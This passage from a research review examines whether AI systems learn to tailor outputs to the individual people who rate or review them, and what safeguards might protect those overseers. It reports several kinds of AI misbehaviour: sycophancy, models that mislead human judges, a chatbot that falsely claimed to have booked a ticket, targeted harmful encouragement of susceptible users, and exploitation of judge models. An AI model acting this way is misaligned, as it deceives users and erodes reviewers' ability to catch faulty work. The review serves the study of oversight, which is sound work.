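*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on data from real people. One dataset came from 1,287 PRISM participants, with an average of six conversations each, and the other from 40 annotators who had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts. The paper's own method gives each rater personal weights, as in the formula above, and learns a starting point from which a few examples can quickly produce good weights. In the Reddit test, the researchers trained on 100 choices from each of half the annotators and used 50 choices to adapt to each of the others. The table shows how often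 each method correctly predicted which of two texts a person preferred.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Best earlier personalised method | 64.4% | 68.3% |
| Cai and colleagues' method, older underlying model | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Cai and colleagues' method, newer underlying model | 65.3% | 69.6% |

The last row benefits from a newer underlying model than most of the competing methods use, so the third row is the fairer comparison. In that row, personalisation added half a percentage point on PRISM and one point on the Reddit summaries. None of the earlier personalised methods beat the pooled model on PRISM, and some did worse.

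Even the best method gained much less than the roughly six points that the judge's identity added in the asylum courts. Raters may mostly want the same things from an answer, their choices may be too inconsistent for any model to predict, or the records may be too short. It would help to know how often these raters would repeat their own choices, because a model can't be expected to predict a person more reliably than that.

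Accuracy may also vary widely between raters, which an average doesn't show. Cai and colleagues' method was about 38% accurate, worse than chance, for the tenth of PRISM participants it predicted worst. But with so few test choices per person, its accuracy would be that low for some participants by luck alone.

### How few examples are enough?

A handful of choices can be enough to learn something about a person. *P-GenRM* (2026) measured how well a personalised reward model predicted Chatbot Arena users after seeing different numbers of their past choices:

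| Past choices per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

The accuracy levels off at three choices, but this shows only how soon this model stops learning. The model may still be missing most of what distinguishes one person from another. On PRISM, the same system's accuracy was between 65% and 68%.

Barreto and colleagues invented their raters, so they could control exactly what there was to learn. Each rater either liked or disliked each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 combinations. After training on some of these raters, the model adapted to 500 new ones. With ten choices from a new rater, it predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices, and with 30 it did well. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when given the same number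 of examples in their prompts. Both models are now old, and knowing how people usually behave is little help in predicting raters whose preferences were assigned at random, so current models might do considerably better with real people.

In the same experiment, the researchers also fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary pooled reward model, but this worked no better than not adapting the model. A model trained on pooled choices may therefore lack the features that distinguish one person from another, and a developer who wants to personalise it later may have to go back to the original data.

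A model that adapts quickly to one person has usually learned from many others first. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error on people in general. When there are many raters, the limit is roughly proportional to:

√((W/n + B) / m)

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of choices each one makes. W measures how much the model's error varies between choices by the same rater, and B measures how much its average error varies between raters. Adding raters reduces both parts of the expression, but adding choices per rater reduces only the part that comes from W. Suppose W is 4, B is 1 and the developer can collect 1,000 choices in total. With 10 raters making 100 choices each, the expression equals 0.32. With 100 raters making 10 choices each, it equals 0.12.

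Models still need some choices from the person they are predicting. *Beyond Demographics* cites an earlier study in which models that represented individual annotators did no better on new annotators than a model that used only the text. *PerSPL* (2026) addresses the case where a user has made only a few choices. A model fitted to those choices estimates how the user would judge a large set of other answers, then trains on both the real choices and its own estimates. This adds training data, but it can also reinforce an early mistake about the person.

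### Simulating an individual

Other researchers have tried to simulate whole people, using interviews and surveys instead of past ratings. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model information about one person, withheld the answers they wanted to predict, and asked the model to answer as that person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model. The table shows how often each method matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

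| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, whoever the person is | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics alone were hardly more accurate than predictions that ignored the person. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Much shorter interviews worked nearly as well, with accuracy falling only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

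Researchers often adjust these results for people's own inconsistency by dividing the simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. Accuracy of 72.8% then becomes 92%. But always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure, so a simulation can score high while having learned little about the individual.

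*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker results with a similar method. The researchers built a "digital twin", a language model given detailed information about one real person, for each member of a group who had answered more than 500 questions. Earlier tests had reported that the twins predicted people's answers 88% as accurately as people repeated their own. The researchers then ran 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and compared each person's responses with their twin's.

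Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 would score 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows how well the twins predicted who would answer higher or lower than others.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
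|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Five hundred answers made the model barely more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. They improved the correlation, but it was still low at 0.20, which means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

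The two studies are compatible. Park and colleagues predicted answers to standard questions about politics, religion and family, which the interviews and surveys partly covered, while Peng and colleagues tested reactions to new situations. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, which may explain some of the difference in results. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that the twins' answers varied much less than real people's. A simulation that pulls everyone towards the average can look realistic but miss the individual differences that make a profile useful. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) likewise argues that realistic behaviour is not enough for a twin's answers to replace a person's in research.

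### From survey answers to a rater's verdicts

Predicting survey answers is very different from predicting a rater's verdicts. A survey question usually asks about a settled attitude, in the same words for everyone. Sometimes the person has practically answered it already. Park and colleagues estimate that participants directly stated the answers to about one in ten scored questions in their interviews, and that the answers to another four in ten could be inferred from what they said.

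A rater compares two texts that may be entirely new. To predict the verdict, a model has to assess the strengths and faults of both texts, then estimate which of those strengths and faults the rater will notice and how much weight each will get. The rater's attitudes may determine the verdict when the texts concern abortion or religion, but they are much less likely to help predict a choice between two versions of a computer program.

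Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for predictions based on interviews and surveys, 0.27 for those based on demographics, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first by 0.21. These results show that a detailed account of someone's life and opinions may be of little help in predicting what the person will choose in a specific situation, although the games did not involve rating AI answers.

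PRISM provides more direct evidence. Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important it was for an AI system to have qualities such as being factual, creative and safe. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite model on the same qualities and how much each had influenced their choice. These ratings correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. A rater's past verdicts are therefore probably a better basis for a profile than anything the rater says in an interview, as they were for the university staff who set salaries.

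Knowing the person improved predictions of survey answers by about 13 percentage points over guessing the most common answer, but improved predictions of real raters' choices by only about one point. The amount of data may explain part of this difference. Park and colleagues had two hours of conversation with each person, while Cai and colleagues had about six short chats from each PRISM participant. An assistant that has worked with one reviewer for a year could have thousands of that person's verdicts. Cai and colleagues deliberately used only a small fraction of the roughly 3,750 choices each of their Reddit annotators had made. Using 150 choices per person instead of 100 improved their method's accuracy by half a point at most.

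## Do AI systems tailor their outputs to the people who judge them?

A lawyer tailors a brief deliberately to persuade a particular judge, but an AI system can tailor its outputs without planning to, because training strengthens whatever the people judging its outputs reward. There is strong evidence that AI systems adapt to what people in general like, and good evidence that they adapt to a user's stated opinions. In simulations, a chatbot has also learned to treat a susceptible minority of users differently. But there seems to be no published study of whether a system learns by itself to suit one identified professional who rates or reviews its work.

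### Tailoring without a plan

Suppose a chatbot praises the user's idea in 10% of its answers, and users approve of 80% of the answers with praise and 60% of those without it. About 13% of the approved answers then contain praise. If the developer trains the chatbot to imitate its approved answers, and repeats this ten times, about two-thirds of its answers will contain praise. Training can therefore make a chatbot flatter people even if nobody intended it and the chatbot has no goal of pleasing them.

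Training can only reinforce an output that the system sometimes produces and the judge sometimes accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with another language model as the only judge. For each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the model gave it at the start by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and each time the kind of answer with the highest product took hold first.

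The outcome also depended on the judge. On hard problems, training against one judge led to exploitation in all three runs, while training the same starting models against a closely related judge did so in only one. These worthless answers so rarely arose on their own that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in an earlier stage of training. Their experiment therefore explains which flaw a system will exploit first, but provides little evidence of how often exploitation happens in practice.

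More capable systems may be able to work out what scores well instead of finding it by chance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to learn how it was scored.

### What people in general like

Sycophancy is the best-documented form of tailoring. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed that language models tended to confirm their users' beliefs, and found some evidence that training on human ratings contributed to this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarises that work and notes that people may approve of answers that support their biases. According to the paper, it was still unclear how much sycophancy came from training on ratings and how much the models had already picked up from ordinary text.

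In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs up. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

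OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

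OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. But it does show why user approval is a poor test of a system trained on it. The trial users were the same kind of judges whose reactions had helped train the update, so they were likely to enjoy the answers that made it worse.

Sycophancy is still common in 2026, but it doesn't seem to be increasing. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a chatbot agreed with users more than it disagreed, and flattered them more than it criticised them, in all 30 tasks. The researchers also sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

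Companies may also have little to gain from making chatbots more sycophantic. When Conlon and Schwardmann told their chatbot to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. People may already get about as much agreement as they like. However, developers can increase sycophancy while aiming for something else. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* which found that training language models to be warm can make them more sycophantic and less accurate.

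### More correct or only more convincing?

A wrong answer that looks right is a more serious problem for oversight than flattery, which an attentive judge can easily notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's work better or only more convincing.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

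For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs by running a few simple tests of their own. The table shows how the human judges' verdicts changed after training, in percentage points.

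| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Increase in wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 24.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 18.3 |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The reading model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for, but the code still failed when tested more thoroughly.

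*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later found serious faults in the code for this experiment's reading task. The code cut the stories so short that for about 86% to 88% of the questions, the model did not receive enough text to work out the answer. The reward models never received the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

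Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and the reward model based on general preferences. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that it was learning to mislead. When they used the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the human judging, the other version of the reading task or the programming experiment, in which the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

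Wen and colleagues said the limited information was part of the design, because people in real life don't have time to check long documents either. That justifies withholding the story from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should lack it too.

A model that can't find the right answer can win approval only by sounding right. The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where the model can often win approval by being right, but it is informative about tasks that are too hard for the system and take too long for the judge to check. The people who judged the reading task were not those whose preferences had trained the reward models. If the answers did mislead them, it was by exploiting weaknesses that many people share, which requires no profile of an individual judge.

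### Matching the reader's stated views

A system tailors more narrowly when it gives different answers to people with different opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this with 1,500 participants, who each completed ten tasks, such as dividing money with another person, choosing investments or taking a position on public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to chat with an ordinary chatbot, chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decide without a chat.

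The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. On average, users received 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. It gave significantly more supporting arguments in 23 of the 30 tasks and significantly more opposing arguments in only one.

Despite this slant, participants who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using the ordinary chatbot than without a chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not drive them apart.

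Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side, allow for this, and still learn something from the facts it mentions. A reviewer could protect themselves in the same way, but only against a slant they expect. The extra sycophancy had an effect because it exceeded what users expected, and choices converged less among people who used AI less often.

A chatbot can match opinions that a user hasn't openly stated. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot inferred users' politics from how they asked questions. As it trained on their feedback, it learned to agree more strongly, even with extreme views.

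Much less is known about whether systems adjust to a reader's stated expertise or job. This matters because auditors are often specialists. If a system produced more careful work when the prompt identified the reader as a security engineer, an auditor identified that way would get better work than ordinary users do.

### Targeting a susceptible minority

Williams and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that feedback can teach a system to behave badly with some people and well with others. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users who gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

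The experiment used about 128,000 different opening situations of four types. In the first version, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent. It also learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when it had failed to, because users gave poor ratings when it mentioned an error and couldn't see what had really happened.

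The researchers then used conversations in which people asked the chatbot for help with personal problems, and made only some of the users susceptible. Each conversation included a short description of the user. Susceptible users came across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving the others appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the trained model received two descriptions that differed only in the user's character traits, and it gave harmful encouragement only to the susceptible user.

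A small group can have this effect because a system that can recognise its members can gain their approval without losing everyone else's. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible, approving of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of good advice 40% of the time. The other 980 approve of harmful encouragement 10% of the time and of good advice 80%.

| What the chatbot does | Overall approval |
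|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone good advice | 79.2% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 80.2% |

Targeting the susceptible users wins the most approval, although the developer would see a gain of only one percentage point. Ordinary tests may also miss the change. After training with 2% susceptible users, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

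Williams and colleagues also had trained models write out their reasoning before answering. The models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and their reasoning quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own benefit. The researchers do not treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces an answer. The training method does not specifically reward intent, and rewarding approval is enough to explain the behaviour.

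The main limitation is that all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues thought repeatedly releasing such a system to real people would be very expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that their result would hold even if only a small fraction of real users gave similar feedback. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how large that fraction is. The model was also small by current standards, although larger models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful when the researchers trained them on feedback.

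The chatbot in the experiment also only had to identify a kind of person, rather than learn one person's history, because the susceptible users shared a recognisable trait. The result held even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible, so the system may be able to use other cues that reliably distinguish the two groups.

Williams and colleagues consider paid raters harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. They note an exception for raters who chat with the model themselves. *Pander Score* also cites a 2025 paper which found that models are often more sycophantic when they have context from earlier interaction.

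### How much does knowing the person add?

Trials of personalised persuasion have tested whether a model is more persuasive when it has information about its audience, by giving the same model information about some participants and withholding it for others. They offer some evidence on tailoring, but their results conflict.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes. Each person's opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when two people debated without it. Human opponents did no better with the information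 than without it.

Reports that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive relied on a different comparison, between GPT-4 with and without those details. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant, but it no longer was after they corrected a calculation error in September 2026. According to the *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), the details raised GPT-4's odds of persuading people by an estimated 49%, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase.

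A much larger trial found a definite but tiny benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Others were trained on personal data or used a reward model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

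Other changes to the models had larger effects. A conversation with a model told only to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, a gain about five times that from personalisation. That instruction also made the models' claims less accurate, as did the other methods that made them more persuasive.

Smaller studies have had mixed results on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts found in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) that messages GPT-4 had tailored to people's personal attributes were no more persuasive than its general ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they warned against concluding that personalisation can't work, since they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it. *Evaluating Language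 Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research as conflicting and cites an experiment in which messages that matched people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than general ones in one study but not in another. Appeals based on false information about the reader consistently did worse than general ones. A system that tailors to the wrong profile may therefore lose more than it would have gained from the right one.

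The two main trials conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues' estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with a small benefit from tailoring, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Hackenburg and colleagues' trial deserves more weight because it is larger, and it suggests that a model's general ability to persuade matters far more than knowing a few facts about the listener.

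Neither trial gave a model a long record of how the same person had decided similar cases, which is what a legal profiler would want most. The trials also measured changes in political opinion, whereas an overseer decides whether to accept a piece of work. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan and Verberne, 2026) found that features of an assistant that changed how persuasive it was did not detectably change how much people relied on it. Participants were more likely to defer to the assistant than to an expert, even when the assistant had no information about them.

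### Model judges

An AI model that judges another model's outputs is the easiest kind of overseer to study individually. A developer can test it on thousands of slight variations of the same answer, which no human reviewer would tolerate, and its tendencies stay the same until someone updates it.

Like human judges, model judges have idiosyncrasies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Neither the quality of the answers nor the order in which they appeared explained this preference, and its size varied substantially from judge to judge.

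Experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that a system trained against a single model judge could learn that judge's particular preferences. But what it learns may also work on other judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a system trained against one model judge learned to produce outputs that misled a different one. A second judge is therefore a weaker check if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

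### Code reviewers and peer reviewers

Software development is the obvious place to look for AI systems tailoring their outputs to real professionals. AI coding agents submit proposed changes, called pull requests, which a project's developers can accept, reject or return with comments. Each pull request leaves a record of who reviewed it and the outcome.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the pull requests of five coding agents. Each agent described its changes in a distinct style, and these styles were associated with differences in how much reviewers engaged, how quickly they responded and how often they accepted the work. The descriptions may have influenced the reviewers, but the agents could also have differed in the quality of their code or in the projects that used them. The comparison doesn't show whether any one agent writes differently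 for different reviewers.

Human reviewers give coding agents plenty of feedback to adapt to. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In another study, of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests, reviewers often raised concerns about documentation and style, on which tastes can differ, as well as correctness. However, many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and other AI agents do a substantial share of the reviewing, so one person's preferences may have less influence than one would expect from the number of comments.

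*Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) presents RebuttalAgent, a system that deliberately profiles peer reviewers to help researchers answer criticism of their papers. The system reads a review and infers the reviewer's overall stance, attitude, main concern and expertise. It then classifies the criticism being answered, chooses a strategy, such as conceding a point, defending it or presenting it differently, and writes a reply using passages from the paper.

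He and colleagues trained the system on about 70,000 criticisms from real reviews, with replies written by other language models. They then trained it further using its own scores of its analyses and replies. On automated measures, it scored 18.3% higher on average than the model it started from, and it also beat more advanced commercial models in human evaluations.

These results do not show that the original reviewers would have changed their minds, nor do they separate the benefit of the profile from that of planning a reply and finding the right evidence. RebuttalAgent bases its profile on a single review, so it is more like a lawyer who studies a judge's questions at a hearing than one who has read ten years of the judge's rulings. Much of what it does is ordinary good practice, since a reply should address the reviewer's concerns. He and colleagues excluded criticisms that called for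 new experiments, partly so that the system would not learn to invent results.

Researchers already have methods, such as *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), for predicting an individual evaluator's choices from earlier ones. They lack evidence about identified professionals who judge the same system for a long time. Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant that learns from one reviewer's approval gradually adapts to that person's blind spots, or whether the reviewer then accepts more faulty work. A rising acceptance rate alone would not show this, because the rate could also rise if the assistant got better at the job, for example by learning to write the documentation its reviewer keeps asking for.

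## Which of the courts' remedies would protect the people who oversee AI?

Adapting to a person often helps them, as when a chatbot gives short answers to a user who asked for them. But suppose a reviewer is checking answers for errors, and training has made the answers shorter because this reviewer never notices a missing caveat. The system is then gaming the reviewer, even if it gives the same answer that pleased the user.

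The difference is that a user's approval is close to being the goal, while a reviewer's approval is only evidence that the work is sound. That evidence becomes weaker when training shapes the work to win approval. A practical test is whether an adaptation makes mistakes easier or harder for the reviewer to find.

### When should a system adapt?

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation because a single reward model trained on everyone's choices loses individual preferences. The loss is more serious when values are at stake, as in the Pell Grant example, where a majority with little to gain outvoted a minority with a lot to lose. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) adjusted a model's sensitivity to toxic language for individual users, which gives people more say over language they find offensive. It also warns that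 making the model more permissive could weaken safeguards.

Personalisation can also serve users badly. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that models with access to a user's history or profile bring up irrelevant personal details, offer a narrower range of information and agree too readily.

There is a strong case for a common standard when reviewers check work. Whether a program has a security flaw doesn't depend on who reviews it, and the people who will rely on the program never meet the reviewer.

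*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) suggests choosing an approach based on what raters are there to do. They may be applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case a rater who departs from their judgement has made a mistake. They may be giving evidence, either about a fact (is this answer true?) or about the community's opinion (would most people find it offensive?). Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, like a "mini-legislature", because they represent the public. Disagreement between raters is a problem if they are judging facts, but useful information if they are reporting what the community thinks.

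Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into separate questions and choosing the raters' role for each. A system could then adapt its tone to each reader, while whoever checks its facts applies the same standard for all readers.

Courts make a similar distinction between addressing a judge's concerns, which gives the judge a better basis for deciding, and choosing the judge, which changes the likely result without giving the court any better reason for it. A coding assistant that writes the documentation its reviewer keeps asking for is addressing the reviewer's concerns. But if its errors are concentrated in files the reviewer never opens, it benefits as an advocate would from a favourable judge, without having to choose its reviewer.

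### How AI training differs from litigation

Courts designed their remedies for lawyers, who profile judges on purpose, but training can fit an AI system to a rater without anyone intending it. The Alabama judges could ask lawyers why they had withdrawn a case. Asking about motives is little use when nobody intended the tailoring, so a developer has to look for it in the system's outputs.

An AI system also gets far more practice than a litigant. Even Texas, which sued the Biden administration at least 28 times, had only a few dozen chances to learn from the results. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with this kind of training, people supplied up to 60,000 judgements, and the language model then made two million attempts, each scored by a reward model trained on those judgements. With that many attempts, a model can learn to exploit a weakness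 that no lawyer would have noticed.

In court, the other side reads the brief and has every reason to point out what it omits. When a rater judges an AI system's answer, usually nobody has that job. The rater may see a competing answer, but it contains no rebuttal of the first.

A criminal penalty like the French one works by deterring people. It can't deter a training process, but the law can still bind the developer who runs one.

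In other respects, developers are better placed than courts, which can't try the same defendant ten times to find out how much the judge affected the outcome. A developer can show the same output to ten people who don't know each other's verdicts, keep some raters out of training altogether, or repeat the training with different raters.

Few authors have compared AI oversight with the courts in detail, although Coyne likens raters to both juries and legislatures. Nobody seems to have tested the courts' remedies against an AI system that adapts to its reviewers, so the case for most of these remedies is an inference from studies of inspectors, peer reviewers and model judges.

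### Hiding the rater's identity

The simplest remedy is to leave raters' identities out of the training data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when a developer pools raters' choices this way, the choices affect the trained model only through the share of raters who chose each answer to each prompt.

In the earlier example, raters A and B judge equally often, and A prefers the short answer 80% of the time while B prefers it 30% of the time. Hiding who is judging lowers the system's best win rate from 75% to 55%. But the shares are calculated separately for each prompt, so the system can still learn the difference if A mostly judges programming and B mostly judges poetry.

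Now suppose both raters like flattery, with A choosing the flattering answer 80% of the time and B 70%. The table shows the best win rate a system can achieve in each case.

| What the system can tell about the rater | Opposite tastes in length | Shared taste for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Who is judging, every time | 75% | 75% |
| Who is judging, 90% of the time, from the topic | 70% | 75% |
| Nothing | 55% | 75% |

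Hiding the raters' identities doesn't reduce flattery, because the system's best strategy is already to flatter everyone. For answer length, the fall from 75% to 55% is a success if A and B are reviewers whom the system should not be gaming, but if they are users, many more of them get answers they don't want.

Anonymity is also hard to maintain once raters write comments. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who explained whether one sentence followed from another. A classifier given one explanation identified its writer 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and was right 96% of the time when given fifty explanations by the same person.

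Identifying one person among hundreds is harder but often possible. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) removed the names from 298 signed reviews of scientific papers and tried to find each reviewer's own paper among the candidates in the same broad field, typically about 414. Their system ranked the right paper first for 34.6% of the reviews, and for 56.4% with a stronger language model. Random guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time.

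Rewriting the comments removes some of these clues. In *I Am No One* (2026), Khan, He and colleagues used language models to paraphrase blog posts and reviews, which lowered a standard measure of automated author identification by 60% to 70%. But Wang and Luo could still link reviews to papers after AI had rewritten the reviews, presumably because a review's content, as well as its style, reveals the reviewer's expertise. Asking colleagues to guess who wrote a comment is not a sufficient check either. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) finds that language models can detect signs of authorship that expert readers miss.

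Training does not set out to identify people, as these researchers did, but it can use the same clues if they help to predict what raters will approve. A bare choice between two answers reveals much less than a written comment, so a developer can protect raters by training on their choices and keeping their comments out of the training data. Survey information about the raters should stay out too, because *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicted people's ratings from their demographics and their answers about their online preferences, without any identifier linking a person to their ratings.

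If the developer discarded identities completely, it could no longer tell whether one careless rater had produced most of the bad data. Raters can also deliberately distort a system that pools their ratings. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that, under its assumptions, a rater can pull the system closer to their own taste by exaggerating that taste.

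It would be better to keep the identities in a separate record, accessible to auditors but not to the training software. That record needs good security. In 2025 a software flaw exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions to the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large AI conference. Reports of harassment, intimidation and attempted bribery of reviewers followed, according to Wang and Luo.

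### Random assignment and rotation

Assigning prompts to raters at random prevents a system from using a prompt's topic to infer who is judging. In the two-rater example, this lowers the system's best win rate from 70% to 55%. Random assignment helps less when a reviewer works with the same assistant every day, because the assistant doesn't need the topic to identify the reviewer. Rotating reviewers limits how long a system can adapt to one person.

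The best evidence on rotation comes from restaurant inspections. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) analysed 426,831 hygiene inspections in Florida between 2004 and 2010. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than inspectors who had been there before. When the new inspectors returned, they too reported fewer violations.

Restaurants might have been adjusting to what their usual inspector cared about, or familiar inspectors might have been paying less attention. To separate these explanations, Jin and Lee used each inspector's full record to estimate how strict the inspector was about each category of violation. If restaurants adjust to their usual inspector, a new inspector should find the most extra violations in categories where she is strict and her predecessor was lax.

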